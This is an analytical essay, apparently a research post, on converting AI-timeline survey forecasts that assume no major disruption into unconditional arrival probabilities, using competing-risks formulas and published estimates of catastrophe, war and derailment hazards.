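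The objection applies to wars too. A world without nuclear war might have no nuclear weapons, or it might have thousands of them and a series of crises that all end peacefully. Governments in these two worlds could spend very different amounts on military AI, so HLMI could arrive at different times. One commenter on the LessWrong essay notes that military needs drove early computing, and that ENIAC produced artillery tables and nuclear weapons simulations. Removing war could therefore remove one reason for developing AI.

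*Interpretability and importance of functionals in competing risks and multi-state models* (Andersen and Keiding, 2010) proposes three principles for this kind of statistic: do not condition on the future, do not treat people as still at risk after they have died, and "stick to this world". The removal reading breaks the third principle. The survival and AI-first readings follow it but condition on the future, because nobody can know today which futures will escape disruption. The unconditional arrival curve follows all three principles.

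Defenders reply that removing other causes of death isolates what they want to study. For comparing cancer survival between countries, Kalager, Adami and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer outcomes research*, recommend figures that remove other causes, though not for telling a patient her prognosis. If cancer is equally deadly in two countries, fewer patients will die of it in the country where more die of something else first, and it would be unfair to credit that country's hospitals for the difference.

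*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* illustrates this with a trial of oestrogen therapy for prostate cancer. In the high-dose group, 26 of 125 patients died of prostate cancer, compared with 35 of 127 on placebo. But 63 patients on the drug died of other causes, compared with 54 on placebo, so each group had 89 deaths in total. Some patients on the drug may have avoided dying of cancer only because something else killed them first. In the extreme case, a drug that immediately killed every patient through heart disease would prevent all deaths from prostate cancer.

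Someone who compares unconditional forecasts of HLMI can make the same mistake, by reading a forecaster's fear of war as a belief that AI is hard to build. For avoiding that mistake, the reply seems stronger than the objection. A respondent can leave war out of her thinking about algorithms and computing power without working out how it would be prevented, and if war barely affects her view of AI progress, it makes little difference how she imagines its absence. The objection is stronger if she expects military spending or access to chips to determine when HLMI arrives. Then "without disruption" could describe several worlds with different dates, and she has to pick one without being told which.

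### Which reading the surveys invite

AI Impacts' instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption is most naturally given the removal reading, like an instruction in a physics exercise to assume no friction. It doesn't specify a date before which disruptions are ruled out, or mention whether HLMI or a disruption comes first. *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* suggests that most people use the removal reading even when a question explicitly asks for the AI-first date, though this is an impression, not a survey finding.

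Still, the instruction doesn't say how long science must continue. The survival reading applies if science must continue until the year in question, and the AI-first reading applies if it must continue until HLMI arrives. The 2011 wording favours the AI-first reading more strongly. It rules out only a catastrophe that "halts progress", and a catastrophe can halt progress towards HLMI only if it strikes before HLMI exists.

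The question's format might also affect how respondents interpret the clause. A respondent who is asked for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year, and who wants to condition on real futures, will probably assume that science continues until that year. If she is instead asked for the year by which HLMI has a fixed probability of arriving, she has no given date, so the obvious endpoint for the condition is the arrival of HLMI itself. Two respondents with identical beliefs could therefore follow the same clause carefully and still give answers that belong to different curves.

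This could make a large difference to the published median. If every respondent used the AI-first reading and expected a 1% yearly disruption hazard, the 2.89% that fits the survey result would be the sum of the HLMI and disruption hazards. The HLMI hazard alone would then be 1.89%, which gives a no-disruption median of 36.7 years and puts the date for even odds at about 2060 instead of 2047.

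## Calculating the unconditional arrival curve

Suppose every respondent used the removal reading, so the survey's combined forecast is a no-disruption curve. A planner still needs to convert it into an unconditional arrival curve. The conversion is simple if every disruption permanently ends AI research and its timing is independent of AI progress. The calculation is more complicated if disruptions delay HLMI or share causes with it.

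### The formula

HLMI arrives by year t if it arrives on some date up to then and no disruption has struck before that date. To get the probability, take each possible arrival date, multiply the chance of arriving then by the chance that no disruption came first, and add up the results:

U(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(u) · S_D(u) du

- U(t) is the unconditional arrival curve, the chance that HLMI has in fact arrived within t years.
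- u is a possible arrival date, in years from the start.
- f(u) is the steepness of the no-disruption curve F at date u. Over a short time du the curve rises by f(u) × du, which is the chance that HLMI would arrive in that short time if nothing disrupted research.
- S_D(u) is the chance that no disruption has struck by date u. If disruptions have a constant hazard d, it is e^(−d·u).
- The integral sign with its limits means adding up these products over every date from 0 to t.

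Disruption removes a much larger share of late arrivals than of early ones. In the example curve, F rises by 2.2 percentage points in the tenth year. With a disruption hazard of 1% a year, the chance of getting that far without a disruption is about 91%, so the year adds 2.0 points to the unconditional curve. In the fortieth year, F rises by 0.9 points, but the chance of no disruption by then is about two-thirds, so the year adds only 0.6 points.

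Statisticians usually write the same quantity with hazards. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding competing risks*, explain that a patient who has the event at time u must first get to just before u without any event, and then have this one. For HLMI, that gives

U(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) · N(u) du,

where h(u) is the hazard of HLMI taken from the no-disruption curve, and N(u) is the share of futures in which neither HLMI nor a disruption has happened by u. The two versions agree because N(u) = (1 − F(u)) × S_D(u) and f(u) = h(u) × (1 − F(u)). The second version is easier to use in a spreadsheet.

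Both versions multiply the two probabilities, which is valid only if the dates of HLMI and disruption are independent. For example, if there has been no disruption before 2040, the chance of HLMI in 2040 must be the same as on the no-disruption curve. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls such an assumption "untestable and unjustifiable" for patients. A forecaster can't test it either, but both probabilities are her own, so she can at least consider whether she believes the two dates are unrelated.

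Unlike the survival reading, the formula needs no assumption about whether HLMI ends the risk of disruption, because a later disruption does not change whether HLMI arrived.

### Year by year

The integral looks forbidding, but anyone can do the calculation for any forecast curve, whatever its shape, by following a large number of futures through time:

1. For each year, find the chance that HLMI arrives in that year if it hasn't arrived already. This is the rise in F during the year divided by the share that was still missing at the start: (F(t) − F(t−1)) / (1 − F(t−1)).
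2. Begin with all futures in the group "neither".
3. Each year, move some futures from "neither" to "arrived" and others to "disrupted", using that year's two chances.
4. Repeat until year t. The total in "arrived" is U(t).

For the example curve, step 1 gives 2.85% every year, slightly less than the continuous hazard of 2.89%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a paper on rules for slowing AI development, explains the difference. A catastrophe hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the chance of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. By the same rule, if the disruption hazard changes over time and its yearly values add up to H, S_D is e^(−H).

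Out of 10,000 futures with a disruption hazard of 1%, HLMI arrives in 283 during the first year, a disruption comes first in 98, and 9,619 remain. In the second year another 272 get HLMI and 94 get a disruption, which leaves about 9,250. Continuing in this way gives the following table:

| Years elapsed | No-disruption curve | Arrived | Disrupted first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 96.2% |
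| 2 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 1.9% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 25.1% | 23.9% | 8.3% | 67.8% |
| 24 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 15.6% | 39.3% |
| 48 | 75.0% | 62.8% | 21.7% | 15.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |

The last three columns add up to 100% in every row, because each future starts in "neither" and can leave it only once. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) gives the general rule that the chances of the different first events add up to one minus the chance that nothing has happened yet. This rule can be used to check a spreadsheet, since if the three columns don't add up to 100%, some futures have been left out or counted twice.

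A 1% annual hazard gives a 21.3% chance of a disruption over 24 years, but it lowers the chance of HLMI by 2047 only from 50% to 45.1%. If disruptions strike whether or not HLMI exists, 213 of 1,000 futures have one by 2047. HLMI arrives before the disruption in 57 of these, and in another 107 it would not have arrived by 2047 anyway. The disruption prevents HLMI by 2047 only in the other 49. Subtracting 21.3 from 50 gives 28.7%, which is too low because it counts all 213 futures as losses.

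### Constant hazards

If HLMI has a constant hazard a and disruption a constant hazard d, the sum has a short formula:

U(t) = a/(a+d) × (1 − e^(−(a+d)t))

The AI-first calculation reached this quantity just before its last step, dividing by 74%. The factor in brackets is the chance that either event has happened by year t. The fraction a/(a+d) is the share of those first events that are HLMI. Allignol and colleagues recommend simulating patients in the same two stages, using the combined hazard to determine when an event happens and then the relative size of the hazards to determine which event it is. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Stegherr, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula to estimate the risk of side effects in drug trials, with a and d replaced by the number of events of each kind per year of patient time.

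With a = 2.89%, the formula gives these results for different disruption hazards:

| Yearly disruption hazard | Unconditional median | Calendar year | HLMI by 2047 | HLMI ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 years | 2047 | 50.0% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 24.4 years | 2047 | 49.5% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 24.8 years | 2048 | 49.0% | 94% |
| 0.5% | 26.1 years | 2049 | 47.4% | 85% |
| 1% | 28.8 years | 2052 | 45.1% | 74% |
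| 2% | 38.3 years | 2061 | 40.8% | 59% |
| 3% | None | None | 37.1% | 49% |

For small hazards, each additional 0.1% a year delays the median by four or five months. This is little compared with other uncertainties in the survey. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years had a combined HLMI median of 34 years, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities had one of 17. Changing the question format moved the median by far more than a disruption hazard of 1% does. (Which hazard is realistic is a separate question.)

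At higher hazards the median rises quickly, to 38.3 years at 2% and 50.1 years at 2.5%. At 3% there is no median, because HLMI comes first in only 49% of futures and the curve never reaches 50%. A median exists only for hazards below 2.89%, the rate at which disruption and HLMI are equally likely to come first.

Raising the disruption risk from 2% to 3% lowers the chance of HLMI by 2047 by less than four points. The change in the median, from "38 years" to "never", exaggerates this effect. The median is so sensitive because the curve is nearly flat when it crosses 50%, so a small change in height moves the crossing point by decades. When disruption risk is substantial, the probability for a particular year is more useful to a planner than the median.

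### Common errors

With a 1% hazard, the unconditional probability of arrival within 30 years is 51.1%. Multiplying F(t) by the chance that no disruption happens through year t gives 42.9%, which is too low. That figure is the product of the no-disruption curve's value after 30 years (57.96%) and the chance of 30 years without disruption (74.08%).

The missing 8.2 points are the probability of futures in which HLMI arrives and a disruption follows, both within the 30 years. Those futures count as arrivals, but the shortcut leaves them out. The error grows with time. The product peaks at 46.4% after 47 years and then declines towards zero, but the chance that something has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later. Because the product never reaches 50%, someone who used the shortcut would conclude that the unconditional forecast has no median, when its median is 28.8 years.

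If HLMI leaves the disruption hazard unchanged, the product is the probability that HLMI has arrived by year t and that no disruption has occurred by then, either before or after HLMI's arrival. An investor who needs both HLMI and an intact economy in 2053 might well want this joint probability, but it is different from the unconditional probability that HLMI has arrived.

Another error is to scale the whole curve by a single lifetime probability of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of a catastrophe within the next hundred years and multiplies every value of F by 0.8. Her probability of HLMI by 2047 falls to 40%, and her median moves from 24 years to 34. But a 20% chance over a century corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.22% a year, and with that hazard the formula gives 48.8% by 2047 and a median of 24.9 years. Scaling the curve therefore puts the median about nine years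 too late.

Scaling this curve by a single number fails because it lowers the probability of an arrival in 2027 to account for catastrophes that might happen in 2110. Scaling by the chance that a catastrophe comes before HLMI, which is 7% here, would make the curve end at the right height. But the curve would still be too low in the early years, because an early HLMI leaves less time for a catastrophe to come first. Only an arrival-conditional curve can be correctly scaled by a single number, because it already gives early arrivals their extra weight.

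A third mistake is to convert a forecast that already allows for disruption, such as a literal answer to the Metaculus question about artificial general intelligence, because this counts every disruption twice. Suppose a forecaster's curve allows for a 1% hazard and has its median at 28.8 years. If an analyst applies the conversion with the same 1%, the result is exactly the curve for a 2% hazard. The median moves to 38.3 years, and the chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 45.1% to 40.8%.

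An analyst can't detect the mistake from the finished curve, because slow AI progress and a high risk of disruption can produce the same curve. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* (2026) makes the general point that, when there are competing events, the curve for one of them no longer corresponds to a single hazard. The analyst has to check the wording of the question and, ideally, how the forecaster interpreted it.

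### Timing within the year

Step 3 of the yearly procedure is slightly incomplete because HLMI and a disruption could both happen in the same year, and yearly figures don't show which would come first. Actuaries have the same problem when they combine separate tables, such as those for deaths and retirements, into one.

*UDD in the Single Decrement Models*, an actuarial teaching text, assumes that each kind of event falls evenly across the year. Then each comes first in half of the shared cases, so

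arrivals = N × q_A × (1 − q_D/2),

where N is the share of futures still in "neither", and q_A and q_D are the year's chances of HLMI and of disruption, each considered alone. Disruptions follow the same rule with the two chances exchanged. *Constant Forces of Transition* instead assumes constant hazards within the year and divides all of the year's first events in proportion to them. In its example, three causes have yearly chances of 2%, 2% and 4% when considered alone, and the first cause claims 1.9404% of the group once all three compete. The even-spread rule gives 1.9405%.

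For yearly steps, the choice of rule hardly matters. With a 1% disruption hazard, the example curve reaches 51.1% after 30 years under either rule. It would reach 51.4% if HLMI always came first in the shared cases, and 50.9% if disruption always did.

The assumed order of events matters more when steps are longer. An analyst who treats the first ten years as one step gets 25.1% by assuming that HLMI comes first whenever both HLMI and disruption would occur in that period, and 22.7% by assuming that disruption does. The half correction gives 23.9%, the same as the exact formula.

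### Between and beyond the elicited points

The hazard in the survey's combined forecast falls over time, although the constant-hazard example curve matches the forecast at 10% and 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, gives two more points on the published HLMI curve, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. The example curve reaches 80% in about 2079, three decades earlier. The survey's hazard stays close to 2.9% a year from 2027 to 2047, then averages about 1.5% over the next 63 years.

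Averaging the curves of people who disagree can produce a falling hazard even if no individual's hazard falls, so a falling hazard does not mean that respondents expected AI research to slow down. Forecasters who expect HLMI soon assign almost no probability to a world that still lacks it in 2080, so the averaged curve's hazard at that date comes mainly from those who expect it late.

To convert the survey's curve from these four points, one has to assume something about the years between them. The simplest choice is a constant hazard within each interval, which gives these figures for a 1% disruption hazard:

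| By | No-disruption curve | Arrived | Disrupted first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9.8% | 3.7% | 86.5% |
| 2031 | 20% | 19.2% | 6.9% | 73.8% |
| 2047 | 50% | 45.0% | 15.7% | 39.3% |
| 2110 | 80% | 63.3% | 28.3% | 8.4% |

(The 2031 row is 0.1 short of 100% because of rounding.)

The result for 2047 is almost identical to the example curve's 45.1%, but for 2110 the example curve would give 71.8%, which is more than eight points too high. The median is also less certain than it appears in the earlier table. It falls in about 2057 if the hazard drops to its lower level right after 2047, and in about 2052 if the hazard first stays at its earlier level. A gradual decline would put the median between those years.

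In medicine, the constant-hazard assumption tends to do less harm. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2020), from the drug-trial project, shows that the assumption was hardly a problem as long as analysts counted competing events. A standard method that ignored those events overestimated risks by a factor of about 1.2 on average. But drug-trial analysts have data for the whole period they describe, while a forecast for 2110 extends far beyond the last year that half of the respondents were asked about.

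One can also calculate limits without choosing a curve between the points. Within each interval, the unconditional probability is highest if HLMI arrives at the start, when disruptions have had less time to occur, and lowest if it arrives at the end. For a 1% hazard, every no-disruption curve that passes through the four points gives an unconditional chance between 42% and 47% by 2047, and between 55% and 71% by 2110. The second range is wide mostly because the last interval is 63 years long.

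Some of the smoothing happened earlier, when the survey team fitted gamma curves to respondents' answers. Respondents never saw these curves. Adamczewski shows that a gamma curve often can't match all three of a respondent's estimates, and that some fits nearly ignore the 10% or 90% answer. When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed. How the survey team combined the curves therefore matters more for the conversion than how it fitted them.

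Grace and colleagues took the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year. The conversion only multiplies and adds, so an analyst who applies the same disruption hazard to every respondent gets the same result whether she converts the curves before or after averaging them. The order matters if she uses each respondent's own hazard, because those who fear disruption most may also expect HLMI unusually early or late. Adamczewski uses the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean, though with very low confidence that it is better. The order matters for the median too, and the analyst has to convert the individual curves first.

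Beyond the last point, we have to guess the shape of the no-disruption curve. The chance of HLMI by year t depends on that curve only up to year t, so the guess cannot affect the figure for 2047. It does affect the chance that HLMI ever arrives, but the possibility of disruption makes it matter less than in the original forecast. The no-disruption curve leaves 20% of futures undecided in 2110. With a 1% disruption hazard, the last table leaves only 8.4% undecided, so the chance that HLMI ever arrives must be between 63.3% and 71.7%, whatever we guess.

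## Choosing the disruption probabilities

The formula gives an unconditional forecast only if the disruption hazard covers the same disruptions that respondents assumed away. If the hazard is narrower, covering only human extinction for example, the forecast is still conditional on no lesser disruptions happening. A broader hazard counts some events twice, because respondents had already allowed for them. The survey's question about the full automation of labor (FAOL) has no disruption clause, so the right hazard for it is zero.

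Published probabilities differ widely, largely because forecasters consider different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert in a 2022 tournament gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 20% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, consider events that need not kill anyone, such as regulation. Their estimates imply a 62% chance that at least one such event would delay advanced AI beyond 2043.

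The 2011 disruption clause refers to a global catastrophe that "halts progress". Few events could stop AI research everywhere, so its probability should be near the low end of this range. The later wording, "major negative disruption", is broader, but nobody has specified by how much.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and the rest were mostly specialists in particular risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others from the same group, then joined mixed teams, and finally saw other teams' conclusions. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve by 2030. For later dates, they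 rewarded participants who correctly predicted one another's forecasts.

A catastrophe, in the tournament's questions, is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. A summary by the institute and Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI, which the table sets beside the totals:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
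|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert column mixes two groups. The totals come from all the experts, while the AI figures come from about 30 specialists in AI.

Participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tournament also didn't settle which group to believe. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that their overall performance was about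 equal. That is some evidence about their judgement, but weak evidence about their ability to forecast a catastrophe in 2080.

The experts were also an unusual sample. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. Another comment mentions a separate survey of the public, in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An employee of the institute replied that this effect was probably weaker among tournament participants. If it did affect them, their true forecasts would be lower and the conversion would matter even less.

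### Catastrophes that AI causes

An analyst who put the experts' 20% straight into the formula would count some of the AI risk in the wrong years. Suppose HLMI arrives in 2045 and kills a tenth of humanity in 2050. This catastrophe is not a competing event, because it happens after HLMI arrives. But if the analyst turns the whole 20% into a constant yearly hazard, she spreads the risk from HLMI over years before HLMI exists. She then counts some futures in which HLMI arrives and causes a disaster as futures in which a disaster prevents HLMI.

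To avoid this, she can take AI out of the total. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, needed the tournament's extinction risk without biological causes. He reasoned that humanity avoids extinction only if it avoids both the biological and the non-biological kind. If the two are independent, their probabilities multiply:

P(no extinction) = P(no biological extinction) × P(no other extinction)

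Rearranging this gives a general rule for removing one cause:

risk from other causes = 1 − (1 − total risk) / (1 − risk from that cause)

For catastrophes with AI removed, the superforecasters' figures give 1 − 0.9095/0.9787, or 7.1%. The experts' figures give 1 − 0.80/0.88, or 9.1%.

Plain subtraction would give 6.9% and 8%. The second figure is too low because it leaves out the other dangers that would remain in the futures where AI causes a catastrophe. In 1,000 futures that match the experts' forecasts, AI causes a catastrophe in 120, and something else does in 80 of the remaining 880. If AI could not cause catastrophes, and those 120 futures faced the other dangers at the same rate as the rest, a catastrophe would occur in 9.1% of all 1,000 (80 out of 880).

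The experts' result is less reliable than the superforecasters' because it combines forecasts from different people. If the AI specialists' own median for all catastrophes was 25%, for example, the remainder would be 14.8%. Clancy faced a similar mismatch and argued that experts' views on different risks were strongly correlated, which should reduce the bias.

A 7.1% risk spread over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 corresponds to a hazard of 0.095% a year, and a 9.1% risk to 0.124%. At a hazard of 0.1%, the unconditional median is 24.4 years instead of 24, as the table in the previous section shows. The chance of HLMI by 2047 falls from 50% to 49.5%. Even a remainder of 14.8% gives a hazard of only 0.21% and a median of 24.8 years.

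The tournament's forecasts can also be used to check the assumption that risk is constant. Superforecasters gave a 0.85% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 and 3.85% by 2050, of which AI accounted for 0.01 and 0.73 percentage points. Removing AI leaves a risk of about 0.12% a year until 2050 and 0.08% a year after that. The 0.12% rate is better for converting a forecast for 2047, but using it barely changes the result.

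Removing every AI-caused catastrophe goes slightly too far, because AI systems much weaker than HLMI could cause one before HLMI arrives, and that catastrophe would compete with HLMI. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a 2025 survey of experts about the language models behind today's chatbots, suggests one possible route. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match expert teams at solving practical problems in virology, among other benchmarks. An AI could pass such tests while still far from able to do every human task, and according to the report, some of the abilities already exist. Experts thought that safeguards could bring the risk back close to its original level. Most epidemics of that size would not stop AI research, but the same abilities could help someone cause a much larger one.

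The tournament did not ask whether AI would cause a catastrophe before or after reaching human level. We can still set limits by leaving either none or all of the AI risk in the total:

| Forecast | Yearly hazard without AI risk | Yearly hazard with all AI risk | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.095% | 0.123% | 24.4 to 24.5 years |
| Experts | 0.124% | 0.290% | 24.5 to 25.1 years |

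So double counting is a real mistake, but with these forecasts it moves the median by less than a year.

Other categories can also include AI risk. One forecaster at Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group that estimated the chances of various precursors of existential risk, commented that it is unclear whether wars caused by AI belong under AI. If two governments fight over who will build HLMI first, a forecaster might count that as either AI risk or war risk. For the conversion, the war's timing matters more than its label, so a war that prevents HLMI has to stay in the disruption probability.

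### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts of catastrophe give similar results when catastrophes caused by AI are excluded. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public in May and June 2026, which used the same definition of a catastrophe. In its rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Under that scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. Clancy's rule then gives a 5.6% chance of a catastrophe from other causes, or just under 0.08% a year.

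In the rapid scenario, though, HLMI or something close to it exists by 2030, so most of those catastrophes would come too late to prevent it. The institute's slow scenario is a better guide to the risk before HLMI arrives, because AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, well below human level. In that scenario, the median expert gave AI a 0.08% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, or about 0.02% a year. This estimates the competing risk from weaker AI, at least for the next few years, and it is too small to affect the conversion noticeably.

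In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave humanity a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. Removing AI leaves 7.4%, or 0.08% a year. Ord was forecasting the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so his figure is only loosely comparable with forecasts of mass death. Still, removing AI from totals of 9%, 15%, 17% and 20% leaves 7.1%, 5.6%, 7.4% and 9.1%, a narrower range. These forecasters disagree mainly about AI, and most of that disagreement doesn't affect the conversion. In the tournament, too, experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

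*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a March 2026 forecast by Metaculus users, who put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%. AI accounts for about three percentage points of that, which leaves 2.1% for other causes, or 0.03% a year.

Great-power war is more likely and harder to classify. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) draws on a survey of nearly 450 experts conducted in November and December 2025. Its highlighted scenarios include one in which fighting breaks out over Taiwan and threatens to become a world war, but the formula requires a probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected older Metaculus forecasts, including a 45% chance of a great-power war by 2043 and a 23% chance of a third world war by 2050. These correspond to hazards of roughly 3% and 1% a year.

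With a hazard of 3%, the example curve would no longer have an unconditional median. But that figure assumes every great-power war would permanently end AI research, which is hard to believe, because some wars would be short and governments at war might spend more on AI. Before using the 45%, an analyst needs to estimate what share of such wars would stop the research permanently. If the share is one in ten, the hazard falls to about 0.3% and the median is about 25 years.

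For a pause in AI development, forecasters also have to decide whether the disruption clause excludes it at all. On a related question in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. Soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

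Neither kind of restriction belongs in the conversion, because a laboratory can build a system that it is not allowed to release. If an analyst mistook the 50% for the chance of a permanent pause by the end of 2030, she would get a disruption hazard of about 15% a year, and the chance that HLMI ever arrives would fall to 16%.

### Derailment by 2043

The largest estimates come from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Their milestone, transformative AGI, is AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at or below the cost of human labor. They also require that people have deployed it at scale, which makes the bar higher than for HLMI.

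They multiply the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the steps before it, and conclude that the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 is 0.4%. The first five steps concern algorithms, learning speed, running costs, robots, and the supply of chips and power. The other five are ways to avoid derailment, for which they also give looser estimates for 2100:

| Cause of derailment | Chance of avoiding it by 2043 | Chance of avoiding it by 2100 |
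|---|---|---|
| Human regulation | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 98% |
| All five, multiplied | 37.7% | 71.6% |

The war estimate combines a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75% chance that such a war would push AGI past the deadline. Most of the 40% comes from the risk of a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Six superforecasters had given a median 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extend to 36% over 15 years. They then raise their estimate of the overall risk of war, because a country that sees a rival approaching AGI might attack while it still can.

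They allow a 5% chance of derailment from natural pandemics and another 5% from engineered ones. They put the chance of a pandemic like the 1918 flu at 18% within 20 years, but expect that most such pandemics would not delay AGI past the deadline. By the estimate they use, that flu killed about 1% of humanity, far too few to count as a catastrophe in the tournament. They exclude pandemics that transformative AGI itself releases, which is necessary to avoid double counting. For depressions, they count one severe case in 200 years of American history, which implies a 10% chance over 20 years, and assume that half of such depressions would delay AGI past the deadline.

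The figures for regulation and AI-caused delay are presented as guesses. AI-caused delay covers the possibility that early AGIs slow further development or persuade people to slow it, perhaps because the AGIs recognise the danger.

#### Can one multiply so many steps?

Multiplying many probabilities almost always gives a small number, whatever the subject. Ten steps with a 70% chance each give less than 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge this and discuss a well-known case where the method failed. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, treating it as six stages with even odds at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so even odds for the sixth are too low. The method also fails if the outcome can happen without some of the steps.

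They reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes, and that they did condition each estimate on the earlier ones. For example, they expect a world approaching AGI to build chip factories faster but also to have more war and regulation. The same method gives a 41% chance by 2100, though for that date they drop the step about learning speed because there would be enough time for training. They argue that the method therefore doesn't always produce a tiny number, and that the low figure for 2043 comes from the tight deadline.

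The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether derailments belong in such a chain. Unlike inventing the algorithms, avoiding war is not a necessary step, because AGI can arrive despite a war, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say. Their 70% is the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, which depends on how long before 2043 AGI would otherwise have arrived. The chain has a separate step for the harm a war does to AI research, but any boost from military spending has to be counted in the other steps, where it is easy to overlook.

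One derailment can also cause another. A war over Taiwan could cause a depression, so someone who has already assumed that no war derails AGI should lower her estimate for depressions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders instead use the historical rate of depressions. They advise readers who think that some steps succeed or fail together to keep the probability of the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for all five derailments would raise the chance of avoiding them all from 37.7% to 70%. Even in this extreme case, derailment has a 30% chance by 2043, far higher than any risk of catastrophe in the tournament.

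#### Derailed, but for how long?

In the table, the combined chance of avoiding derailment rises from 37.7% for 2043 to 71.6% for 2100. The chance of avoiding permanent derailment cannot rise over a longer period, so the derailments must be mostly delays. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that by 2100 there would be time to recover from decades of disruption, so only a lasting inability to build AGI, or a lasting lack of interest in it, would matter.

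An analyst can adjust a forecast for 2043 by multiplying it by 37.7%, because that figure is already the chance that nothing pushes AGI past that date. This would lower the example curve's chance of HLMI within 20 years from 43.9% to 16.5%. If she leaves out regulation and AI-caused delay because she thinks respondents had already allowed for them, the chance would fall to 26.3%. With a catastrophe hazard of 0.1% a year, the formula instead gives 43.5%.

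The two lower results probably exaggerate the effect for this curve. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period, when even a short delay would push it past the deadline. They tell anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment estimates substantially. In the example curve, more than half of the probability of arrival before 2043 falls in the first ten years.

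The figures for 2100 fit the formula better, although they still include some delays that would end after 2100. Spread over 77 years, they imply an annual hazard of 0.23% for war, pandemics and depression, and 0.43% for all five causes.

### Which definitions matter

The next table applies the formula to the main definitions of disruption, assuming that every disruption permanently ends AI research. In each range, the first figure comes from the tournament's superforecasters and the second from its experts, with AI risk removed.

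| What counts as a disruption | Yearly hazard | Unconditional median | HLMI by 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.01% to 0.04% | 24.0 to 24.2 years | 50.0% to 49.8% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity | 0.10% to 0.12% | 24.4 to 24.5 years | 49.5% to 49.3% |
| War, pandemic or depression that delays AGI past 2100 | 0.23% | 24.9 years | 48.8% |
| The same, plus regulation and AI-caused delay | 0.43% | 25.8 years | 47.8% |
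| War, pandemic or depression that delays AGI past 2043 | 2.6% | 53 years | 38.6% |
| The same, plus regulation and AI-caused delay | 4.9% | None | 31.4% |

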